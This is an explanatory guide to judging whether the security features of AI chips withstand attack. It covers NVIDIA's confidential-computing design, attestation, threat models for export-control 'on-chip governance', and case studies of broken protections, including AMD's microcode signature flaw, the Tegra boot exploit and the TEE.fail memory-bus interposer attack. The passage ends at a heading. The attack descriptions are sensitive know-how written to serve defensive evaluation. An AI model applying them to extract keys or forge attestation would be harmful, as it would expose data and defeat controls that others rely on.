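# How to assess whether the hardware security features of AI chips withstand attack

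## What security features does an AI chip have, and who relies on them?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first developed for computer graphics. The American company NVIDIA is the leading designer of GPUs for AI. An AI chip also has a few small control processors that start it up, manage its memory and take commands from the rest of the server. These run low-level software called firmware. A hardware security feature is a protection that the maker builds into the chip or its firmware, rather than one a user adds later in ordinary software.

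Chip makers promote these features, and buyers have begun to make plans that rely on them. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protected processing on three successive generations of its data-centre GPUs (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin). Hospitals and banks would like to process records on rented machines without revealing them to the machines' owners, and some policy researchers would like governments to enforce export rules through the chips themselves. Whether anyone should rely on a feature for such purposes depends on how well it withstands attack, and assessing that requires knowing what the feature is supposed to do.

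### What each feature promises

Most checks on a chip depend on an earlier check. The root of trust is the part on which every other check depends and which nothing else checks. It is usually a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite, together with a secret key that the maker burns into the silicon. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) names immutability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) as the foundation of the root of trust. Immutability is meant to keep this starting point as it was when the chip left the factory, but it also means that a mistake in the unchangeable code can't be fixed.

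Firmware, unlike the root of trust, has to change over a chip's life, so the maker signs each release. A signature is a number that the maker computes from the firmware and a private key, and nobody without the key can produce it. Secure boot is a start-up process that checks the signature of each piece of firmware before running it. Signing and secure boot are together meant to ensure that the code on the control processors came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since, but signed code with a security flaw still passes the check.

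Old firmware still carries a genuine signature, so an attacker who controls the machine could reinstall it and bring back a flaw that the maker has since repaired. Rollback protection prevents this, typically with a counter in the chip that can only increase or a list of versions that the maker has revoked.

Other features protect data. A GPU exchanges data with the server's central processor (CPU) over a standard connection, PCIe, and with other GPUs over NVIDIA's own link, NVLink. Link encryption is meant to prevent someone with a probe on the wires from reading that data. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, which also attaches a keyed fingerprint to every message so that the receiver detects any alteration. Both ends keep a running count that enters into the encryption, so a message that an attacker records and sends again fails the check. Memory encryption is meant to keep data secret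 while it is in memory chips outside the processor. Access firewalls are circuits that block outside reads and writes to protected memory and to control registers, the small storage cells through which software configures the chip. They are meant to stop even an administrator with full rights over the server from looking in or changing settings.

A processor that combines such protections can offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that shields code and data even from the machine's operator. Confidential computing means processing data inside TEEs. Remote customers need to verify that this protection is present. They do so through attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report that lets them establish what the chip is and what firmware it runs. Like signing, attestation covers only identity and state, so a chip with an undiscovered flaw can still produce a correct report.

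Tamper detection is meant to catch people who physically open the device. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes tamper-evident devices, on which tampering attempts leave indelible traces, from tamper-proof ones, which make physical inspection less necessary. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device.

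NVIDIA added these protections over several generations, according to its introduction to confidential computing on the H100 GPU. The Volta generation introduced firmware authentication. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, revocation of old firmware and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs a chip to cause an error at a moment that helps the attack. Hopper, the H100's generation, added a root of trust on the chip and a measured boot, which records a fingerprint of what the chip loaded.

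### The H100 from power-on to use

The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, and it shows how the separate features depend on one another. A cloud customer rents a confidential virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer running on a shared server. The CPU keeps the machine's memory encrypted and closed to everything else on the server, including the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. Intel's version of this CPU protection is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's design, GPU-CC for short, extends the protected area to the GPU.

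NVIDIA has published overviews of GPU-CC but no full specification. The most detailed public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) from IBM Research and Ohio State University. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted the traffic between the software and the GPU, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Some of what follows is therefore reconstruction, and the accounts disagree in places.

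The adversary in this design is the machine's operator, or anyone who has taken the operator's place. GPU-CC's protections should work even if that person controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, taps the link between CPU and GPU, or writes different firmware to the GPU. GPU-CC does not guarantee availability, since an operator can always cut the machine's power.

#### Start-up

The operator first sets the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. During the restart, firmware wipes the GPU's memory and state and enables the firewall before opening the PCIe connection.

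NVIDIA's security processors start in a fixed order, according to an NVIDIA engineer's post in the developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* On boards that have a separate security chip, the external root of trust, that chip starts first and authenticates the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a control processor inside the GPU. The FSP's own unchangeable start-up code then authenticates the same firmware. The FSP is followed by the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources, and SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and verifies incoming data.

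The GSP's firmware comes from outside the GPU, as part of the driver that runs on the CPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends the FSP a message with the location of a small initial firmware image and the data needed to check its signature. The FSP verifies and starts that image, which then verifies and loads the GSP's main firmware. A tampered driver could withhold the firmware or send invalid firmware, but if the checks work, the GPU would not run the invalid firmware.

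SEC2's role is less certain. The GSP starts SEC2 according to the forum thread. Gu and colleagues found that the handover is hidden inside the hardware, but they saw signs in the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. The kernel documentation describes a start-up on both generations that does not involve SEC2. Sources also differ on which processor signs the attestation report. It is SEC2 in Gu and colleagues' reading and the GSP in the forum thread. Gu and colleagues think this difference is unimportant for security because all the candidates sit inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer, but an evaluator would still want to know which processor signs the report when deciding which to examine first.

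#### Session keys

Once the GSP is running, the GPU and the customer's virtual machine need a shared secret. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. During the session, the driver and the GSP agree on the secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps it from anyone eavesdropping on the connection.

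Both ends derive every other key from this master secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Copy-engine traffic uses separate keys for each direction, and the privileged part of the driver does not share its keys with ordinary programs.

The CPU blocks the GPU from accessing the virtual machine's private memory, so data pass through a staging area called the bounce buffer, which anyone on the host can read. The virtual machine encrypts a batch of data and places it in the buffer. A copy engine then fetches the batch, checks it and decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's memory. Results return the same way. However, researchers have found that some metadata about this traffic pass through the buffer unprotected.

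Data inside the GPU's package are unencrypted. NVIDIA does not encrypt the H100's own memory, reasoning that it is in the same package as the processor and so out of reach of everyday physical attack tools. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe data as encrypted in GPU memory too, which appears to be a mistake. They study the newer B200, but release notes from NVIDIA (2025) mention memory encryption only for a different Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package.

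#### The firewall

In normal operation, an administrator of the host can read and change the GPU's control registers through an address window on the PCIe link. Confidential mode activates a circuit called the BAR0 decoupler, which hides most of these registers. Gu and colleagues read all of the window's roughly 4.2 million positions with the mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions (about 0.02%) still returned a value.

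The scan is good evidence that the firewall exists and is active. It does not show whether the exposed registers matter, and NVIDIA has not published what they do, except to say that operators need some of them to manage the GPU. The firewall should also block writes, but the scan tested only reads.

#### The attestation report

The customer still needs proof that the device at the other end is a real H100. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given device or authority. The H100 uses a chain of five certificates. The lowest is for the attestation key, which signs the reports. The GPU derives this key from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. The other four certificates, in ascending order,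 are for the individual device, the NVIDIA authority that provisioned it, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority.

A program called the verifier checks the chain. It can run in the customer's virtual machine, where it replaces the driver's root certificate with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a complete forged chain. It also uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Then it fetches the report, which contains 64 measurement records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of a component or setting. It compares these with reference values that NVIDIA publishes and signs for each release. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state, which it must be in before it accepts work.

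Each step of this check depends on NVIDIA, which made the device key, runs the revocation service and publishes the list of good measurements. With the report, a customer no longer has to trust the cloud operator, but has to trust NVIDIA more. Customers without a network connection can verify from local copies, but those may be out of date and miss a recent revocation.

#### Why the CPU matters as much as the GPU

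GPU-CC relies on the CPU's TEE to protect the virtual machine. The virtual machine holds the customer's data before they go to the GPU, and it runs both the local verifier and the driver, which holds the session keys. An attacker who breaks into it can take the keys and read the traffic, or alter the verifier so that it accepts anything, without attacking the GPU's defences. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines GPU-CC, and they cite eight works on weaknesses in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX.

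A security assessment should therefore cover an H100 with a particular CPU, at particular firmware versions on both, rather than the H100 alone. So a careful customer asks for two attestation reports, one for the virtual machine on the CPU and one for the GPU.

### Who relies on the features, and for what

Cloud customers use confidential computing to keep their data private. Without it, a customer's prompts and a model's answers sit unencrypted in the host's memory, where a cloud company employee with privileged access, or an intruder with the same access, can read them. The slowdown used to be an argument against confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid put the loss of throughput on well-configured Blackwell systems at about 1 to 3% for running models and 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs, so more customers can now rely on it.

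The owners of AI models worry that someone will steal the weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights are the whole product, and they fit on a few disks. A company that wants to run its model in someone else's data centre can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until it has seen a valid attestation report. The chip then has to keep the weights secret from the data centre's operator for as long as they have value, which may be much longer than a single prompt stays sensitive.

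Operators rely on the same features to check that the chips they receive are genuine and that nobody changed the firmware in transit or while an earlier customer was using the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur advise operators to run attestation on all hardware before they start any customer's virtual machine. CNAS reports that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

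Governments are mostly prospective users. In January 2024, CNAS proposed that the United States enforce export controls partly through the chips themselves. Under its proposed operating licence, a security module would block the chip unless it had a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add location checks, which would let an owner show that its chips have not gone to a forbidden destination, and checks of which chips an owner has connected into one cluster. Both groups also see a use in international agreements, where a TEE could confirm how much computation a training run used without revealing the model or the data.

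In these uses the chip's owner may be the attacker. An owner who wants to evade a licence can take the chip apart, and can ruin several while learning how to break into the next. NVIDIA's white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what confidential computing should withstand, which is defensible for cloud chips in a guarded data centre. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. O'Gara and colleagues would want resistance to attackers as capable as states.

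NVIDIA opposes part of this programme outright. Its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* calls hard-coded, single-point controls a bad idea and a gift to hackers. CNAS had argued that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor back doors. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, since CNAS has an open, documented licence in mind and much of NVIDIA's complaint concerns hidden access. But a licence check that can stop a chip is in effect a kill switch, even if it is openly documented, and someone who learned to forge or block the licences could turn off other people's chips. The check would therefore need to resist attacks by outsiders as well as by the chips' owners.

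### Present, switched on, correctly built, tested

Vendors and buyers often say that a chip "has" a security feature, which can mean any of four things. Evidence for one is seldom evidence for the next.

A chip may have a security feature that no one can use yet because software doesn't support it. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, but software support for its confidential computing came only in July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. That was an early-access release, and NVIDIA made it generally available later. A feature of a chip generation may also be missing from some products. NVIDIA's page on the Blackwell architecture advertises confidential computing, but the DGX Spark, a small Blackwell machine, does not support it, according to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

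Whether a feature is switched on depends on the mode and the software version. The white paper of August 2025 describes encrypted NVLink traffic among up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but the release notes of the same month still limit each confidential virtual machine on Blackwell to one GPU. In the eight-GPU mode for Hopper, traffic between the GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted. A developer mode behaves much like the full one but leaves the performance counters open, which can reveal what a program is doing. In that mode the GPU's ready flag is already set, so the GPU accepts work without a prior check. Attestation would reveal the mode only to a customer who runs it.

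A feature that is present and switched on may still contain mistakes in its design or in the circuits and firmware that implement it. Attestation cannot reveal these mistakes, because the reference measurements describe the firmware that NVIDIA meant to ship, including any errors in it. People have to examine the design and the code to find them.

A further step is to have a capable attacker, with stated skills, access and money, try to break the feature. The result holds for attackers of roughly that strength. A feature can be called robustly secured when tests show that it meets its stated guarantee against a stated attacker. Asad and Grunseid did not test this. They ran eight B200 GPUs in confidential mode and measured the overhead that encryption added at each boundary, which is solid evidence that the mode was on and working. They took the guarantee as given and expressly left out of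 scope whether the boundary would hold against an adversary.

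## Why is the presence of a feature weak evidence?

A data sheet can establish that a chip has secure boot or link encryption, but having these features is weak evidence that the chip is secure, because makers of insecure chips advertise them too. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how weak this evidence is.

### How far presence should change a buyer's mind

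Call a chip robust if its feature would keep its promise against a stated attacker, and weak if it would not. An observation helps to tell the two apart only if it is more likely for one than for the other. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the chip is robust) ÷ P(observation, if the chip is weak)

The new odds that the chip is robust equal the prior odds (the probability that it is robust divided by the probability that it is weak) multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the observation provides no information.

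Suppose a buyer thinks a chip has a 20% chance of being robust, then reads on its data sheet that it has a certain security feature. Suppose also that all robust chips have this feature, as do 90% of weak ones. Of 100 chips, 20 would be robust and have the feature, and 72 would be weak and have it. A chip with the feature therefore has a 20 in 92 chance of being robust, or about 22%, so reading the data sheet should raise the buyer's confidence by less than two percentage points.

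Both the 0.20 and the 90% are assumptions chosen for illustration. With the prior held at 0.20, the result depends on how common the feature is among weak chips:

| Share of weak chips with the feature | Likelihood ratio | Probability of robustness once the feature is seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 0.20 |

A security feature would be good evidence that a chip withstands attack if few weak chips had it. Secure boot may once have been like that, when only makers who cared a lot about security paid for it. But features spread as buyers ask for them and competitors copy them, and adding a signature check is much easier than making sure that nobody can bypass it. Among the large chip firms, these features are probably already so common that having them is weak evidence of security. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and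 NVIDIA have many of the features that on-chip governance would need.

A long list of features is still weak evidence that a chip is robust. If 90% of weak chips had each of five features, independently of one another, seeing all five would give a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raise the probability of robustness to 0.30. But makers tend to ship these features together, so a weak chip with the first four very likely has the fifth, and seeing the fifth adds almost no evidence.

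Better evidence comes from results that a weak chip would seldom produce, such as surviving a long attack by a capable team. Even a certificate from an independent laboratory is not conclusive, because some certified products have failed.

### A wrong cryptographic choice

The flaw Google found in AMD's processors matters for AI chips because GPU-CC depends on CPU protections such as AMD's SEV-SNP. Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a CPU that determines how the CPU carries out a program's commands. AMD can patch the microcode after sale, and the CPU should accept only patches AMD has signed.

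In September 2024, five Google researchers told AMD that they could bypass this check. According to Google's advisory, reproduced in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), the team had made its own arbitrary patches for four generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 4.

The mistake was the choice of hash function. A signature normally covers a short fingerprint of a file, which a hash function computes, rather than the file itself. This is safe only if nobody can construct a second file with the same fingerprint. AMD used a function called CMAC, which cryptographers designed to let two parties who share a secret key check that nobody has altered their messages. It protects against people who lack the key, but someone who has the key can construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

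All the CPUs that check patches in this way need the same key, so anyone who extracted it from one chip could attack all the others. Security engineers call this a class break, an attack that works on every chip of a type with little extra effort once it has been found. Google wrote in its fuller account, which Solar Designer quoted in a later message, that it was safe to assume such a key would not stay secret forever. AMD's key was public from the start. The key found in an old Zen 1 chip was an example that the US standards institute NIST had printed in a publication, and AMD went on using it until at least Zen 4.

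Google released a test patch to show that the attack worked without giving attackers a harmful tool. The patch made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, but it also marked the number as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it.

The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine. An administrator can already read everything on an ordinary server, but SEV-SNP is meant to withstand administrators, as heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* points out. The attack therefore required no more access than SEV-SNP's designers assumed an adversary would have. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and acknowledged that it could compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of a protected virtual machine.

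AMD fixed the flaw by replacing CMAC with a secure hash function. The company first published its bulletin in February 2025 and added Zen 5 to the affected products in April, so even the maker took time to establish how far the problem extended. A related flaw in the same check affects AMD's Instinct MI300A, an AI chip that combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package, according to GCVE's *GHSA-FXG4-QP5Q-79P3* (2025), a public vulnerability record.

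A data sheet that listed signed microcode would have been accurate throughout those years. Google's team had to reverse-engineer the update process to learn which function AMD used. If AMD had published the design, a cryptographer would probably have objected to CMAC immediately, so a published specification is better evidence than a statement that a check exists.

### A flaw in code that nobody can change

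The unchangeable start-up code in a root of trust can contain ordinary programming errors, as it did in NVIDIA's Tegra X1, a processor for mobile devices. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) names Google's Pixel C tablet and NVIDIA's Shield media player as other products that used the chip.

The Tegra X1 had secure boot, but it also had a recovery mode that could be reached through the USB port. In April 2018 the researcher Katherine Temkin disclosed an attack that exploited a buffer overflow in this mode, an error in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. According to Cisco (2018), an attacker could use the overflow to bypass secure boot and run unverified code. The attacker needed physical access to the device but no privileges on it. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018) says the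 flaw also affects some other Tegra processors released before 2016. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* said that later Tegra chips and the company's GPUs did not have it.

NVIDIA could not correct the start-up code in chips it had already sold, because that code was immutable. Cisco, which used the X1 in some of its products, released an update that permanently disables recovery mode. The faulty code is still in the chip, but nobody can reach it through recovery mode.

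Security updates work for an owner who wants to be protected. A console owner who wanted to run unauthorised software had no reason to install them, and a company trying to escape an export restriction would have no reason to either.

A second Tegra flaw also broke secure boot, but NVIDIA could repair this one because the error was in the bootloader, a later stage of the start-up software that the company could still change. Triszka Balázs published an exploit for the flaw, called Selfblow, in 2019. By his account, it completely defeated secure boot on nearly every Tegra device released up to then. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* reports that NVIDIA fixed the flaw for one of its products, the Jetson TX1, with a software update.

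### A restriction that its maker undid

Governments that want chips to enforce rules against their owners have a precedent in gaming hardware. In February 2021 NVIDIA introduced the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company hoped that miners would leave the cards to gamers. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes NVIDIA's statement to *PC Gamer* that users could not remove the limiter because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

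In March NVIDIA itself released a driver without the complete limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reports that two news sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, ran the driver and found that it no longer slowed the card. Notebookcheck reports speeds of 25 million hashes (attempts at the mining puzzle) per second with the limiter and 45 to 50 million without it. NVIDIA said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development, and withdrew the driver.

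By then people had copies of the driver. The cards accepted it because it carried NVIDIA's genuine signature, and it had no expiry date. It was the first driver for this card without the limiter, and it was enough on its own to let users bypass the limiter.

The signature check worked as intended, and nobody had to break it. A laboratory that examined only the card would have missed the problem, because the failure was in how NVIDIA prepared and released software. If a feature depends on signed software, an assessment should therefore also cover who can sign a release and what they check before signing.

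Smith notes that the damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks for mining still worked. A similar mistake might do more damage to an export restriction. Rollback protection takes effect only once a device has received information that a release is out of date, and an owner who likes the faulty release will avoid updating. The security module that CNAS proposes would address this by also blocking any chip whose firmware was out of date, but the whole restriction would then depend on the module and on the people who issue its updates.

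### A feature that is off, or that nobody checks

Some protections are optional, so a list of a chip's features does not show whether a particular device uses them. After the Tegra disclosure, the computer-module maker Toradex told its customers in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) that the flaw mattered only to those who used secure boot, and that it planned no action. The other customers lost no protection, because their devices did not check signatures anyway.

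Attestation is useful only to customers who check the version numbers in the report. AMD says in its bulletin that a virtual machine can use the version numbers in its SEV-SNP attestation report to confirm the microcode fix. A machine without the fix can also produce a genuine, correctly signed report, but with older version numbers. A customer who verifies the signature but does not compare the versions with AMD's minimum values would accept that machine.

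Such machines may remain in use for years. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), which uses Google's name for the flaw, explains that a complete repair needs new start-up firmware (BIOS) from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. A computer without the new BIOS can't load microcode in the new format, so it also misses later microcode fixes. Administrators have to look up the processor and microcode versions themselves and compare them with AMD's table. More than a year after AMD shipped the fix, the signature check may therefore be trustworthy on one server but not on another with the same CPU.

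### Gaps in timing and error handling

Protections can also lapse at particular moments or fail without warning. *Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) describes several examples in AMD processors. One involves SEV-SNP, which uses a table in main memory to control which software may access which data. The table protects itself in normal operation, but Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich showed in 2025 that a malicious hypervisor could corrupt it while the system was setting it up.

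In 2025, Gregory Price, an engineer at Meta, discovered another flaw, which affected an instruction that supplies random values for making cryptographic keys. Under heavy load, the instruction could return zeros on Zen 5 processors and still report success, so the software had no signal that its keys might be predictable.

Bryant works for Intel, AMD's main competitor, and all five of the flaws he discusses are in AMD products. The flaws are useful examples but weak evidence about which company's chips are safer, since researchers have published weaknesses in Intel's TDX too.

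A feature may also work as intended and still fail to protect a buyer from an attacker its designers did not try to stop. TEE.fail, a 2025 physical attack on processors with memory encryption, is an example.

### What presence is still worth

The same arithmetic makes the absence of a feature strong evidence of weakness. Absence would prove that a chip was weak if every robust chip had the feature, but a few robust chips may achieve the same protection in another way, as NVIDIA aims to do by keeping the H100's unencrypted memory inside the package. Suppose that 2% of robust chips and 10% of weak ones lack a given feature. The likelihood ratio for absence is 0.2, and the probability of robustness falls from 0.20 to about 0.05. Data sheets are therefore an easy way to rule chips out, provided that the buyer checks whether something else offers the same protection as the missing feature.

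A feature also has to exist before its maker can strengthen it or a tester can attack it. AMD could repair its signature check through updates because it had built a way to deliver them.

A flawed protection still takes some effort to defeat. Finding the AMD flaw took specialists, and the Tegra attack required physical access to the device. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) relays AMD's statement that it had no reports of the microcode attack in any system. This is mildly reassuring, although a cloud operator who used the flaw to spy on customers would be unlikely to report it.

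The argument that a security feature makes attacks harder is weakest against class breaks, where one attack works on every device of the same type. Google published its tools in March 2025, so attackers no longer need to repeat the research. They still need administrator rights and an unpatched machine, but a dishonest operator already has both. It is therefore worth asking whether a feature makes attacks harder for every attacker or only for the first.

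Policy proposals for on-chip governance mostly accept that existing features are only a starting point. In their CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers write that much of the required functionality is already widely deployed, including on cutting-edge AI chips, and that moderate development effort would probably supply the rest. They see adequate hardware security as the main technical challenge, and think that how much hardening the existing technologies need depends on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial.

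*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) reflects a similar change of emphasis. An earlier proposal was to put an off-switch in firmware, which would be the fastest option to deploy because it would use security hardware that chips already have. The 2025 paper warns that sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure could defeat such a switch. It proposes building thousands of security blocks into future chips, each of which would separately check that the chip's use is authorised. This should make physical tampering much harder, but it would help less against a design error like AMD's, because all blocks with the same design would contain the same error.

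CNAS recommends testing security features as well as adding them, through red-teaming and bug bounty programmes that would start with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the hardware security features of today's AI chips. It also suggests that the US Department of Commerce vary export licences by destination according to the security features on each device. If the department granted licences based only on which features a chip has, chip makers would have a reason to add features but much less reason to make them withstand attack.

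## Against which attackers must a feature hold?

A claim that a chip is secure can be assessed only if it specifies who the attacker is, what access they have and how much they can spend. For example, AMD's flawed microcode check was adequate against other cloud customers, because they have no administrator rights on the host, but it gave no protection against the server's operator, who has those rights.

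A threat model states which attackers, with what access and resources, a feature has to stop. It can change while the feature's name stays almost the same. AMD designed the first versions of SEV, its encryption for virtual machines, for a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", according to *Threat Model*, documentation from the vendor enclaive. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as hostile. Both encrypt memory, so a data sheet that listed only memory encryption would not show the difference.

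### From remote users to state laboratories

The attackers who matter for AI chips range from strangers on the internet to governments.

| Attacker | Access | What the feature has to withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user | Sends requests to a service that runs on the chip | Malicious inputs |
| Co-tenant | Rents a virtual machine on the same server | Attempts to cross the boundary between customers, including through side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar effects) |
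| Malicious host administrator | Controls the host's operating system, hypervisor and updates | Altered drivers, outdated firmware, direct reads of memory and registers |
| Owner with physical access | Can open the server, attach devices and replace parts | Probes on the wires, fault injection |
| State laboratory | Can buy many chips, take them apart and study their circuits | Extraction of keys from the silicon, altered circuits |

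Attackers lower in the table are generally more dangerous, but an attacker's access and budget can vary independently. A technician who replaces parts in a data centre can touch the server but may have no administrator rights and little money. An intelligence service with a huge budget may be able to reach the chip only over the network. Stating the two separately is therefore better than picking a row.

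The cost of an attack also changes over a chip's life. O'Gara and colleagues point out that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper. A company may be able to afford an attack that only a state can afford today while the chips are still in use. But circuits are also getting smaller and gaining layers, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the part worth attacking.

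### The three settings in the CNAS report

For governments it also matters how much an attacker fears discovery. CNAS distinguishes three settings by this fear and by how much attackers spend. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. The first setting might include a cloud company tempted to bend a reporting rule, the second a firm that secretly unlocks its chips but hopes to keep buying more, and the third a government that has withdrawn from an agreement.

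Tamper evidence can be enough against covert attackers if inspectors visit, but an open attacker will break the seal anyway. Whether a measure counts as "tamper-proof" also depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues use the term for measures that no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to defeat, and "tamper-resistant" for measures that are too expensive for some relevant attackers to defeat, but not all. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof if the only relevant attackers are companies, but tamper-resistant if they include states.

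*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a condition for deterring covert attackers from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

probability of detection × cost of discovery > expected gain from cheating

If cheating would gain a company $20 million and discovery would cost it $200 million, inspectors need more than a 10% chance of detecting the cheating to deter it. That may be easy when many chips are involved. Suppose an owner has tampered with 5% of the chips in a large data centre, and that opening a chip always reveals the tampering. Inspectors who open 60 chips at random will find at least one altered chip with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But if the owner has altered just one chip out of 10,000, the same inspection has a 0.6% chance of finding it.

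Tamper evidence therefore works much better against cheating that needs many altered chips than against an attack that needs only one. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack that needs only one altered chip.

### What TEE.fail found

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed *TEE.fail*, a physical attack on the TEEs of current server processors. Their paper starts from the observation that people rely on these TEEs for protection that chip makers do not promise. The makers say that their server TEEs do not fully protect against someone with physical access. But many blockchain services let any computer join from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation report, and the operator of such a computer is a stranger who can open the case. Defenders of these services often argued that physical attacks required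 a laboratory and expensive equipment.

The researchers asked what such attacks cost, whether hobbyists with little money could carry them out, and how best to defend against them. They cite an earlier cost figure of about $170,000, which comes from the 2020 paper *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. In that study, Lee, Jung and colleagues watched the unencrypted addresses that a processor sends to its memory and learned from the pattern of accesses what a protected program was doing.

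Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. It included an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and lets an attacker observe the traffic between them. They were the first to carry out such an attack on servers with DDR5, the newer generation of server memory. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. The attacker needs physical access and control of the host's operating system, both of which an operator already has.

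On the Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key on which attestation depends. TDX shares this key with SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines. A small program signed by Intel holds the key and uses it to certify the keys that sign a machine's reports. The test machine had the status "UpToDate", meaning that it had the required updates and customers should trust it fully. With the key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report, including reports for computers with no TEE protection.

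They then used the key against real software, including dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model outside any TEE, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

The researchers didn't need to break the GPU to do this, because they could forge the CPU's report. A model owner who releases a decryption key after seeing both reports could therefore send the key to an unprotected machine.

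The result for AMD was narrower. AMD had added ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a virtual machine's memory but does not hide the data crossing the wires. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them.

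### Why the encryption did not help

The researchers did not have to break the cipher, because these processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address under the same key always produce the same ciphertext, so someone watching the wires can see when a value recurs, even though they cannot decrypt it directly. If they can also work out which ciphertexts stand for certain known values, they can compile a dictionary and recognise those values when a program uses them in a secret calculation.

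Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this weakness by mixing in a value that changed with every write. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Chuang and colleagues say Intel chose the weaker scheme to support up to 1 TB on servers. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption in existing CPUs, and Sakurai thinks it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Processors already in data centres will therefore probably keep the weakness until their owners replace them.

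### WireTap and Battering RAM

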